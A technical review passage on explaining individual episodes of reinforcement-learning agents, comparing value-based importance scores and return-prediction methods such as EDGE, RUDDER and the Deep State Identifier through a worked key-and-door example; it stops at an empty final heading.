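# Explaining One Episode of a Reinforcement-Learning Agent: Key Steps and Inferred Sub-Goals

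## What it means to explain one episode

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training usually produces a neural network whose workings people cannot read directly, so researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of such systems understandable. Most work in the field explains either one choice the program made or its general way of acting. A much smaller body of work explains how a single complete run, called an episode, came to end as it did.

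### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that acts on an *environment*. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. These four items make up one *transition*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which may be deterministic (one fixed action in each state) or stochastic (a probability for each action). An *episode* is a sequence of transitions from a starting state to an end, such as the end of a game.

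The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode. The sum is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker route to the reward is worth more than a slower one. In tasks of known length, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

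Two more quantities come up in nearly every method. The *state value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, which need not be the policy's choice, and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action. Under a deterministic policy, the chosen action has an advantage of zero, because V(s) is already the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy.

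Much of the difficulty in explaining an episode arises because V and Q are averages over many possible futures, while an episode is the single future that happened.

### A key, a slippery floor and a door

In a small invented example, the agent must fetch a key, cross a slippery floor, open a door and reach a goal. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, without discounting. The return is therefore 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every V and Q is a probability of success. The policy is deterministic, and the agent has one alternative action at each step. The episode below ends in success.

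| Step | Q of the chosen action | Q of the alternative | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to key | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pick up key | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cross floor | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 (0.30 had it slipped) |
| Walk to door | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Open door | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Step to goal | 0.90 | 0.80 | success |

At the start the agent has a 60% chance of success. Most alternative moves lower its chance only a little, since the agent then returns to its usual policy and can often recover, but leaving the key behind lowers it to 10%. On the floor the agent slips half the time. The 0.60 in the second column is the average of its chances of success after a slip (30%) and after a clean crossing (90%). This time it did not slip. Even next to the goal the agent fails one time in ten, so the last step also went well partly by luck.

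### One decision, one episode, the whole policy

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample question for each scope of explanation: why the agent chose a particular action at a particular moment (a decision), which moments were critical for the outcome (an episode), and how the agent makes decisions in general (a policy). For the key-and-door agent, these questions become why it picked up the key instead of walking past, how this run came to succeed, and whether the agent always goes for the key first.

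Each scope has its uses. *STACHE* (2025) argues for explaining single decisions, using the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well and then turns into a wall. It is useful to know which features of that state led to the turn, and how small a change to the state would have prevented it. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue for explaining whole trajectories, using the example of a self-driving car. They think that explaining why the car took one route over another is more informative than explaining why it braked at a single intersection. That depends on who is asking, since an engineer investigating the braking would want that one decision explained. But an explanation of one decision can be entirely correct without showing whether the decision affected how the run ended.

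An explanation of one episode can miss a fault that shows only across many episodes. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. Each play on its own is a good song and needs no explanation. The fault is how often the song recurs, so a close study of one episode could miss it or focus on circumstances peculiar to that episode.

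Authors use the word "local" in different ways. Most use it for explanations of one decision. *STACHE* does, and so does *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which uses the opposite term, "global", for explanations of the policy, the way the agent learned and the decision problem it faces. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) make the same distinction in *TREX*. But Guo, Wu and colleagues call the result of *EDGE*, their 2021 method for finding the important steps of a run, a "local explanation of that episode". Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for descriptions of where the policy leads within a fixed number of moves from the current state. Clifford and colleagues contrast their work with local explanation and classify it as a policy-level method, although it explains a trajectory, the record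 of a run.

A *single-decision explanation* accounts for one action in one state. An *episode-level explanation* accounts for how one run reached its outcome, and a *policy summary* accounts for how the agent behaves across many situations.

### Two questions about the same run

Someone who has watched the key-and-door episode might want to know which steps decided whether the agent succeeded. The answer is a short list of *key steps*, usually the steps that rank highest on some *importance score*. The viewer might also want to know what the agent was heading for at each stage. To answer that, an explanation divides the episode into stretches, here to the key, across the floor to the door, and through the door to the goal. The state or condition the agent is heading for in a stretch is a *sub-goal*.

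A step can have a clear sub-goal but matter little to the outcome. Walking to the door has an obvious sub-goal, but the alternative at that step would have lowered the chance of success by only 0.05. Picking up the key both completes a stretch and matters a great deal. The two kinds of answer also serve different purposes. Guo and colleagues want developers to find and repair the steps where a policy went wrong. Luss and colleagues want people to be able to predict what the agent will do next. In a grid of four rooms, their method identifies the doorways as the intermediate states the agent heads for.

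Inferring sub-goals calls for some caution, because almost any movement fits some purpose. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers how to work out which actions deserve credit for a later result, makes this point formally. Any trajectory maximises a reward function that gives 1 for ending in that trajectory's final state and 0 otherwise. An observer could therefore describe an agent that ended up in a corner by accident as having tried to get there. So the path alone is weak evidence for a sub-goal. It helps to know that many of the policy's likely paths run through the same state, which Luss and colleagues try to establish. The survey also points out that calling a state a goal is ambiguous, because the agent may be meant to finish there or only to visit it on the way, as with a sub-goal such as the key's location.

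Cutting a run into pieces also doesn't supply sub-goals by itself. Rajapakse and colleagues split runs of simulated robots into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces. For a running robot, they have in mind contrasts such as long leaps, which are fast but use a lot of energy, versus short strides, which save energy. These groups usefully describe styles of movement, but they don't show which state, if any, a leap was heading for.

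### Three senses of "affecting the return"

Which steps count as key depends on what it means for a step to have affected the return. Researchers have used at least three meanings, and the same episode can have a different key step under each.

**Prediction.** Guo and colleagues collect many episodes of an agent and their final rewards, then fit a model that predicts the reward from the recorded states and actions. The steps that carry the most weight in the prediction count as important. The method is practical because it requires only recordings, not access to the agent's network or value functions. But a step can predict the result without doing much to cause it. In the key-and-door task, an agent that has just opened the door succeeds nine times in ten, so a model trained on many runs might give the open door a lot of weight. The open door is informative largely because the agent has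 already taken the key and crossed the floor without slipping.

**Replacement.** *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) judges a step by how the final reward changes if the agent acts at random there. In the paper's example, the video game Pong, the agent can move its paddle anywhere for a few steps while the ball travels towards the opponent, and the result will probably be the same. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move is likely to lose the point. By this standard, the important step in the key-and-door episode is picking up the key, where the alternative lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.10.

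Replacement also distinguishes good actions from necessary ones. The survey of credit assignment describes a task in which the first action alone determines the return. All later choices lead to the same return, so every later action is optimal but none contributes to the result.

It is less clear whether value functions are predictive or causal. The survey treats Q as a measure of statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, easier to learn than a causal quantity but more brittle when the environment changes. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) instead treats the advantage, Q minus V, as the causal effect of an action on the return. The disagreement seems to be more about estimation than definition. Q(s,a) by definition describes an intervention in which the agent takes action a in state s, regardless of its policy, and follows the policy from then on. An estimate of Q from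 recorded runs is a correlation, and it will mislead if something missing from the recorded state influenced both the choice of action and the result.

**Chance.** Pan and Schölkopf start from two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One wins. The winner's choice of numbers did lead to the prize, but the other person's choice was worth exactly as much on average, and the difference between them came from the draw. To separate the two influences over a whole episode, they first consider an environment without randomness. There the advantage at step t equals

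A(sₜ,aₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The sum of these advantages along the episode, each discounted by γᵗ, is G − V(s₀), because every V term except the first cancels. The return G therefore equals the average return from the starting state plus the discounted advantages of the actions.

In a random environment the terms no longer cancel, because the advantage averages over all the next states that could have followed and the episode contains only the one that did. What remains at each step is

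B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′)],

the value of the state that followed minus the average value of those that might have. The full decomposition is then

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ,aₜ) + γB(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)].

Pan and Schölkopf call the A terms skill and the B terms luck, and they treat luck as the moves of a second player, nature, who picks the next state. They developed the equation to help agents learn from recorded data, but it also works well for explaining episodes to people. On the slippery floor, the agent's choice hardly mattered (0.60 against 0.55 for the alternative), while the clean crossing raised its prospects from 0.60 to 0.90. No other step in the run brought a comparable rise.

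The same concern appears in other research on how agents learn. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes common training methods for crediting an action with every later reward, whether or not the action contributed to it. It proposes comparing the actual return with an estimate of what would have happened under the same external conditions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test of whether a method can tell the two influences apart. The first action sends the agent down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns a reward, while on the luck branch a coin toss near the start determines this and the last action has no effect. The actions in between have no effect on either branch. A correct method should therefore give the last action credit on the skill branch and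 none on the luck branch. Hindsight credit assignment, an older approach, fails because both branches end in the same observation, so the final observation doesn't show which branch the agent took.

A list that ranks "picked up the key" first and a list that ranks "did not slip" first can both correctly explain the same success. The first is more useful for deciding which of the agent's habits to preserve, while the second is more useful for judging whether to expect the agent to succeed again.

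### Where the two families of method sit

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and then by how they explain it. Its three targets are the policy, a sequence of interactions and a single action, which closely match the three scopes. Only 13 papers explain sequences, the fewest for any target. By comparison, 29 summarize the policy, which is only one of several ways to explain it. Of the 13, six compare the agent's run with an alternative one, and three use a human-readable version of the task's actions. The remaining four look for "important elements", the parts of a sequence that did most to achieve some objective. Key-step methods belong to this last group, which includes *EDGE* and two papers by Saulières and colleagues.

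Rachum and colleagues found a similar pattern, counting 11 papers on trajectories, 105 on actions and 192 on policies. Their count is not independent evidence, because one of the three surveys they pooled was by Saulières and colleagues. Both counts are probably slightly low. Saulières stopped selecting papers at 2024, and the list of sequence-level works omits *StateMask*, which addresses the same question as *EDGE*. But a few missing papers would not close such a large gap.

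Saulières's survey places the sub-goal method of Luss and colleagues in a different category, explanations of a single action. It belongs to a group of five works that justify an action by the sequence likely to follow it. This fits the method's original form, which starts from a current state and looks ahead. Applying it at successive states of a recorded run divides the run into stretches, each with its own sub-goal. However, these are the sub-goals of the paths the policy would probably take, and a run with unlikely outcomes can deviate from those paths.

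## Scoring steps with the agent's value function

Many training algorithms learn an estimate of V or Q to improve the policy. The importance scores that require the least computation reuse that estimate, so they need only a few subtractions at each recorded step, with no further training or reruns of the episode. Some compare the actions available in a state, while others measure how the estimated value changed from one state to the next.

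### Gaps between actions

The most common score is the difference between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a).

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses this gap to choose clips for a video summary of an agent's policy. In its driving example, the choice of whether to take a highway exit scores high because missing the exit can cause a long delay, while the choice between one city turn and the next scores low because the arrival time is about the same either way.

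The worst action can be a poor baseline when an agent has many actions, because some are usually terrible and the agent would never take them. Amir and Amir acknowledge this limitation. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the average Q over all actions instead of the worst action's Q. Their score measures how much the agent would lose by acting at random for one step, and they call a state critical if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

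Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, arrived at a similar score by asking when a decision is worth making at all. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) They give the agent one extra action, the lazy action, which hands the current step to a fixed default policy. Every other action carries a charge η. They prove that the best policy takes control only where the *lazy gap*

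G(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a)], with a drawn from the default policy,

exceeds η. If the default policy acts uniformly at random, this is the same formula as Huang and colleagues' score. The proof gives the number a concrete meaning: it is the most the agent should pay to choose its own action in that state.

Jacq and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As they raised the penalty for taking control from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so only to pass between rooms or to reach the treasure. In the video game Bowling, it took control only while preparing its throw, since its actions have no effect once the ball is rolling. These agents were newly trained on the altered task, so their Q values include future penalties. Anyone can apply the lazy-gap formula to an existing agent's Q values,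 but the same guarantee doesn't hold.

A third version subtracts the second-best action's Q value from the best action's. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses this version for Pacman, where several of the agent's nine actions are redundant and always have low Q values. For a driving task with five distinct actions, the paper keeps the gap between the best and worst Q values.

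The three versions can score the same step differently. In the table below, the first row is the key pickup from the key-and-door example. The second row adds another, equally good way to pick up the key, and the third puts a deadly pit beside the path to the door.

| Step and its Q values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up key (0.60, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
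| Pick up key, two good ways (0.60, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Walk to door past a pit (0.90, 0.85, 0.00) | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

If there are two equally good ways to pick up the key, the second-best gap falls to zero, even though leaving the key behind does as much harm as before. If there is a pit nearby, the other two gaps are larger for an uneventful walk than for the original key pickup, because they count the step into the pit, which the agent never takes. So the ranking depends partly on how the designers defined the list of actions.

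Jacq and colleagues compared the three gaps on their grid. The lazy gap marked only the key, the doorways and the treasure. The second-best gap marked every state on the best route about equally, while the gap between the best and worst actions mostly reflected closeness to the reward. Discounting would make the best-worst gap behave this way. If the treasure is worth γᵈ from the current state and a wrong move adds two steps, the gap is γᵈ(1 − γ²), which grows as the agent gets closer. But discounting affects the average gap in the same way, so the lazy gap may be more selective for another reason, such as the charge for taking control. They also compared the gaps only by looking at maps of one small task.

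All of these gaps depend only on the state, not on the action the agent took or what happened next. A large gap therefore shows that a decision mattered, but not that the agent got it right. To find mistakes, one can subtract the Q of the agent's action from the best Q. The difference is zero for a best action and positive for any worse one.

### The change in value across a transition

The other kind of score follows the agent's prospects through the run. Before a step, the agent can expect a return of V(s). Afterwards it has received r and can expect a further V(s′). Without discounting, the step has changed its prospects by r + V(s′) − V(s). Adding and subtracting Q(s,a) splits this change in two:

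r + V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s,a)].

The first bracket is the advantage, the part due to the agent's choice. Q(s,a) averages over everything that could follow the action, so the second bracket is the part due to chance. It equals Pan and Schölkopf's luck term B plus any luck in the reward.

If V and Q are exact, the first bracket averages zero over the actions the policy might choose, and the second averages zero over the outcomes that might follow. This gives a check on the value estimates. If the chance term at the slippery floor averaged above zero over hundreds of runs, that would reflect errors in the agent's value estimates rather than luck.

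Computing B from its definition requires the probability of every possible next state, which is rarely known. Pan and Schölkopf trained an additional network to approximate it. Someone explaining a finished episode can avoid this if the agent has both V and Q, because the second bracket can be computed from V, Q and the recorded reward. If only V is available, Huang and colleagues suggest estimating Q by simulating one step of each action.

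Over an episode of T steps, the changes add up neatly:

Σ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = G − V(s₀).

When the scores are added up, the intermediate V terms cancel, and V is zero once the episode has ended. The total is therefore exactly the difference between the reward the agent earned and the reward it could have expected at the start. Unlike the sum of the advantages alone, the scores add up this way in random environments too, because they use the states that actually followed. (With discounting, V(s′) becomes γV(s′) and step t has weight γᵗ.) The sum of the gaps between actions has no particular meaning.

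### Both scores on the key-and-door episode

The table gives the best-minus-worst gap for each step of the earlier example, together with the change in value and its two parts.

| Step | Action gap | Change in value | Choice | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to key | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up key | **0.50** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross floor | 0.05 | **+0.30** | 0 | +0.30 |
| Walk to door | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
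| Open door | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step to goal | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The changes in value sum to 0.40, the difference between the return of 1 and the expected return of 0.60 at the start. The last step contributes 0.10 because the agent receives a reward of 1 from a state valued at 0.90.

The action gap is largest at the key. V does not change there, because this agent always picks up the key and the value of 0.60 already accounts for that. The change in value is largest at the floor, where it is due entirely to chance.

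Both answers are right because the two scores measure different things. The action gap shows which decision the agent must not get wrong, while the change in value shows why this run succeeded when four in ten fail. The agent picks up the key in the failed runs too, so picking it up can't explain why this one succeeded. If the agent had slipped, the action gap at the floor would still have been 0.05, but the change in value would have been −0.30.

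The choice column contains only zeros because the policy is deterministic. If the agent instead picked up the key only four times in five, with the same two Q values, V at that point would be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. Picking up the key would then score +0.10 for choice, and leaving it would score −0.40. The choice score includes the policy's own randomness, so the agent would get the +0.10 even though it picked up the key by chance.

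In the doctoral thesis *On Actions that Matter*, Ferret (2022) argues that explaining agents and assigning credit during training both involve estimating the importance of actions. The example of the key shows that the two purposes can require different estimates. A choice score of zero suits a training algorithm, which has nothing to correct at that step, but is much less useful to a person who wants to know whether the key matters.

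### Ranking whole runs by closeness to the goal

In December 2025, Clifford and colleagues extended the best-minus-worst gap to whole runs in *Know your Trajectory*. They multiply the gap at each step by a second term,

I(s,a) = [maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)] × R(s,a),

and score a run by the average of I over its steps. They tried several versions of R, including how far the chosen action's Q lies above the average for that state and how strongly the policy favours one action. They settled on R = |V(s)/V(s_final)|, which they call V-Goal and intend as a measure of closeness to the goal.

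To test it, they collected runs from throughout training, to include both good and bad ones, and examined the five that each score ranked highest. In Acrobot, where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, V-Goal's top five averaged 68.8 steps, against 70.0 for the plain gap. The difference was much larger in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. V-Goal's top five earned an average reward of 207 in 319 steps, while the plain gap's top five earned 117 and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. This may be because a single bad move could always endanger a hovering craft, which keeps its average gap high even though it never lands.

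Clifford and colleagues conclude that closeness to the goal is essential for recognising good runs, but their LunarLander results only partly support this. Another version of R also measures closeness through V, using V's position between its lowest and highest possible values. Its top five runs earned only 121 and also ran to the step limit. The version that compares the chosen action with the average has no goal term, yet its top five runs earned 188 in 433 steps.

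The V-Goal formula also gives odd results in Acrobot. Each step has a reward of −1, so an accurate V is strongly negative far from the goal and close to zero near it. The ratio |V(s)/V(s_final)| is therefore largest when the agent is furthest from the goal.

In the second test, Clifford and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked run was better than its alternatives. At each state along the run, they replaced the original action with a different one and then let the policy continue. Every alternative to V-Goal's run was worse, taking longer in Acrobot and earning less reward in LunarLander. In both environments, some alternatives to the plain gap's run were better on the same measures.

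This is reasonable evidence that V-Goal finds good runs, but weaker evidence that the individual actions made them good. The procedure selects the run with the best outcome among the top-ranked ones, and almost any partial rerun of an exceptional run is likely to turn out worse. A fairer test would also rerun the policy from each state with the original action kept.

The method is also less useful for a fully trained agent. Clifford and colleagues note that such an agent's runs are nearly identical in quality, so ranking them explains little. They suggest that future work look for the few critical states within a single run, which is what key-step methods try to do.

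### When the value function misleads

Errors in the learned V or Q affect all of these scores. Amir and Amir tested summaries of three Pacman agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred the gap-based summaries to the alternatives only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the other agents' Q values may have been too inaccurate to identify the important states, but also note that weaker agents have fewer skills to show.

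Inaccurate values are a particular problem in failed episodes. Suppose the agent leaves the key behind because its network wrongly gives both actions a Q of 0.60. The gap at that step is zero, so the score does not flag the mistake a developer needs to find.

If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, an exact value function V equals the return from the start, and every later change in value is zero. Any change in a learned V during such an episode is therefore estimation error, even if it looks like a turning point.

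Even an accurate value function is often nearly flat over neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, a wrong move that adds two steps lowers the expected return by only about 2%, so an error of a few percent in Q can change the ranking of steps. The differences are small because each gap in Q accounts for only one wrong move. Every step of the walk to the key could score 0.05 even if wandering off for the whole walk would make the run fail. Cheng and colleagues object more broadly that a value function does not always reflect how much a state matters to the final reward.

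The size of a gap is also hard to interpret on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten without changing which policy is best. The ranking of steps within an episode stays the same, but fixed thresholds and comparisons between agents become unreliable. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which tests whether a robot's values match its tester's, avoids this problem by using the tester's own values to find the critical states. The tester then checks whether the robot acts well in those states.

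Outsiders may not have access to the value function. Cheng and colleagues assume that an explainer can only see the agent's observations and query its actions. If the action probabilities are available, an explainer can instead treat a state as critical when the policy strongly favours a few actions. Huang and colleagues tried this and found it less reliable than using Q. Their training method rewarded the policy for randomness, and the policy could exploit quirks of the environment to appear more random than it was.

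Outsiders who have a simulator can also estimate Q directly by restarting the episode from a recorded state, forcing each action in turn and letting the policy continue from there. Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. In the key-and-door example, with two standard errors as the criterion, distinguishing the gap of 0.50 at the key from zero would take about six runs per action, and the gap of 0.05 at the slippery floor would take about 780.

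## Learning to predict the return from the recorded episode

Someone without the agent's value function or a simulator may still have recordings of many episodes, each with its return. A separate model can learn from these recordings to predict an episode's return, and the steps its predictions depend on are taken as the key steps. The methods differ mainly in how they find those steps.

### Credit for changing the prediction

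Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, built a model of this kind to speed up training. Many tasks pay out only at the end of an episode, so the agent takes a long time to learn which actions earned the reward. RUDDER moves the reward forward to those actions. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. At every step, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the credit for that step is

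hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

The credits add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the final prediction differs from the actual return, a correction at the end makes up the difference.

This closely resembles the change in value across a transition. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the ideal credit is the difference between consecutive Q values, Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁). In the key-and-door episode, the chosen action has a Q of 0.60 for the first three steps and 0.90 after that, so the clean crossing again raises Q by 0.30. But the credit goes to the next step, "walk to door", because the prediction at the crossing takes into account the agent's action but not its result. The first step receives 0.60 because there is no earlier prediction to subtract. Picking up the key receives credit only if the recordings include episodes in which the agent left the key behind.

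A predictor can be accurate without using the step that mattered. Suppose the screen shows the key in the agent's inventory from the pickup until the end. The network can then predict the return from the inventory at the last step, without using the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps, so the key appears in the input only at the pickup. For Atari games, they also gave the network the current frame, which makes the remedy less complete.

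The network's memory also reduces false credit. A network without memory predicts the return afresh from each state, so any fluctuation in its errors shows up as credit. An LSTM's errors tend to persist between steps, so they largely cancel when consecutive predictions are subtracted. Even so, Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method can produce spurious rewards and struggles with very long episodes.

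In a version of Bowling that gave reward only at the end, RUDDER assigned credit to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. With RUDDER added, a standard training algorithm learned faster on average in 32 of 52 Atari games and reached higher final scores in 29.

These results show that the credits help training, but credits can do that without being correct. Misplaced credit can slow training, but it doesn't change which policies are best as long as each episode's total reward stays the same. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later training method that gives every step an equal share of the return, which would be useless as an explanation of an episode.

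### EDGE and its shared weights

Guo and colleagues designed EDGE for explanation. Its importance scores are part of the prediction model, so no second method is needed to extract them.

The model begins with a recurrent encoder, a network with memory, such as an LSTM. At each step it reads the state and action and produces a short list of numbers, hₜ, that summarises the episode so far. Another small network turns the last summary into a second list, e, that describes the whole episode.

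The next part is a Gaussian process, a way of fitting an unknown function on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel measures the similarity. In EDGE it equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. EDGE adds two such functions together, one for steps and one for episodes:

fₜ = α₁ · f_step(hₜ) + α₂ · f_episode(e).

The step part gives similar values to steps with similar histories, whether they come from the same episode or different ones. The episode part does the same for whole episodes. The model learns the weights α₁ and α₂ that balance the two parts.

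After this, each step has a single number fₜ. The output is a weighted sum:

predicted return = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T.

The weight wₜ is the importance score of step t. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has a set of weights for each result and converts the sums into probabilities. A penalty on large weights during training encourages the model to rely on few steps. Guo and colleagues trained the Pong model on 21,500 episodes, and it correctly predicted the winner in 99.9% of the test episodes.

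The weights are the same for every episode, so step 37 always has the score w₃₇, whatever happens at that step. Guo and colleagues therefore call the weights a global explanation. To explain one episode, they take the steps with the highest weights and add any steps from that episode that the step part of the model treats as closely related to them.

This can go wrong when events shift in time. Suppose the agent usually picks up the key at step 20, but this time it takes a detour and arrives at step 35. Step 20 stays on the list even though nothing happened then in this run. Step 35 is added only if the model computes a high similarity between the two steps, which the detour makes less likely. The problem is smaller when an agent's games start alike and unfold at the same pace, because the same step number then usually marks a similar moment in each game. This may partly explain why EDGE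 did well in Guo and colleagues' fidelity tests, which used the shared weights.

The formula has another weakness. The episode part has the same value at every step of an episode, so it affects the prediction only through the sum of the weights. Moving weight from step 37 to step 90 leaves the episode part's contribution unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that in Pong the episode part separates the games into a cluster of wins and a cluster of losses. If it can account for most of the prediction by itself, the recorded results provide little guidance about which steps should get the weight.

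### Weights for each episode

The supplement to the EDGE paper describes a variant in which a small network produces a separate set of weights for each episode. An extra penalty keeps the weights from changing much when the input changes slightly. Guo and colleagues apply the variant only to tasks with distinct outcomes, such as wins and losses, because a continuous return makes the calculations much harder. The variant was slightly less faithful to the agent than the basic version, and its explanations were less stable under small disturbances to the episodes. The basic version was guaranteed a perfect stability score because its weights are fixed and don't change when an episode is disturbed.

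Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, apply return prediction to security and safety tasks, including malware that evades detection, attacks that spread through a computer network, and self-driving cars. Analysts in these fields often need to know why one particular run failed, and Yu and colleagues consider EDGE's explanations too general for that. Their model predicts the return as

θ(x₀)·g(x₀) + θ(x₁)·g(x₁) + … + b,

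where xₜ is a recurrent network's summary at step t, and θ and g are further networks. The importance of a step is the size of θ(xₜ), which varies between episodes.

The ranking still depends partly on all the episodes, because AIRS first discards the step numbers at which the state correlates only weakly with the final reward across the whole collection. Without this filter, AIRS was much worse at finding important steps in Yu and colleagues' cryptocurrency-mining task. But the filter can remove a step that mattered only in one unusual episode, such as the late key pickup at step 35.

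AIRS proved useful in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of an attacker spreading through a network. In one failed run, AIRS highlighted a step after which the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. When Yu and colleagues replaced the action at that step with a random one, the agent went on to capture the entire network. They then found two faults in the reward design. It rewarded attacks between machines the agent already owned, and it did not penalize wasted time. Correcting both raised the success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% in one network layout and from 80.5% to 92.5% in another. Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

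The method works best for single steps or short stretches. When the researchers randomised six steps in the mining task, or 30% of the steps in the driving task, the steps AIRS chose affected the reward less than randomly chosen ones. The researchers suggest that any long stretch of random actions ends such runs early, whether or not the steps were critical.

### Hiding the frames that the prediction can do without

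Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use even less information: videos of the episodes and their returns, without the actions. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, belongs to the same small group as EDGE in Saulières's survey. It trains two networks together. A predictor estimates the return from the video, and a detector assigns each frame a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the frame by this number leaves it intact at 1 and blacks it out at 0. The numbers together form a mask, and the detector learns to minimise

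λ₁ · (prediction error with the mask) + λ₂ · (sum of the mask values) − λ₃ · (prediction error with the mask reversed).

The λ values set the balance between the three terms. With the first term alone, the detector could keep every frame, so the second term rewards it for keeping fewer. The third term rewards it for leaving no useful information in the frames it rejects. If five frames each reveal the result, one is enough to predict it accurately, but the detector has to select all five to make the rest uninformative.

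Liu and colleagues first tested this in a grid of six rooms, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the states just before and after picking up a key or opening a door as critical. The detector scored 80.3% on F1, which combines the share of labelled states it found with the share of its choices that were correct. When they used only the first term of the formula, the detector marked every state as critical, so its F1 score was 69.0%.

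The detector's scores also depended on what had happened earlier. States around opening a door averaged 81 out of 100 when the agent had the key and 67 when it didn't. Opening the locked door scored 88, while ordinary states averaged 54. The mask therefore dims routine frames without fully hiding them, and the ranking of states is more informative than their scores.

Another test measured how much information the mask preserved. The predictor was right in 98.7% of test episodes with every frame, 98.4% with the mask and 55.6% with the mask reversed. This is good evidence that the detector finds what the predictor uses.

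It is weaker evidence that these frames decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues collected the grid episodes from an optimal planner and an agent that explored at random. If most of the failures came from the random agent, the predictor could do well just by recognising purposeful movement. The high scores for keys and doors suggest it learned more than that, but a purposeful agent also opens more doors.

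Nobody had labelled the critical states in Pong, so Liu and colleagues tested their detector by disturbing the agent's action whenever it reached one of the 30 top-ranked states. The agent's win rate fell by 77.7 percentage points when the detector had been trained on that agent's games and by 85.9 points when it had been trained on games by ten agents, compared with 65.5 points for EDGE. However, disturbing 30 randomly chosen frames lowered the win rate by 54.9 points, so much of the damage would have occurred with any choice of frames. Liu and colleagues took the EDGE figure from Guo and colleagues' paper, where disturbing the steps chosen by RUDDER lowered the win rate by only 19.9 points. That is less than the drop from random frames, so either RUDDER chose worse than chance or the two experiments were too different to compare directly.

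Liu and colleagues also attacked agents whose games the detector had never processed. The table gives the fall in win rate, in percentage points.

| Agent under attack | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| New random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
| Different amount of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
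| Different network design | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

The detector trained on one agent did worse than random choice on new agents, apparently because it had learned signs of a turning point that held only for that agent's style of play. With ten agents in the training data, the detector worked well on new agents.

### Predicting success without causing it

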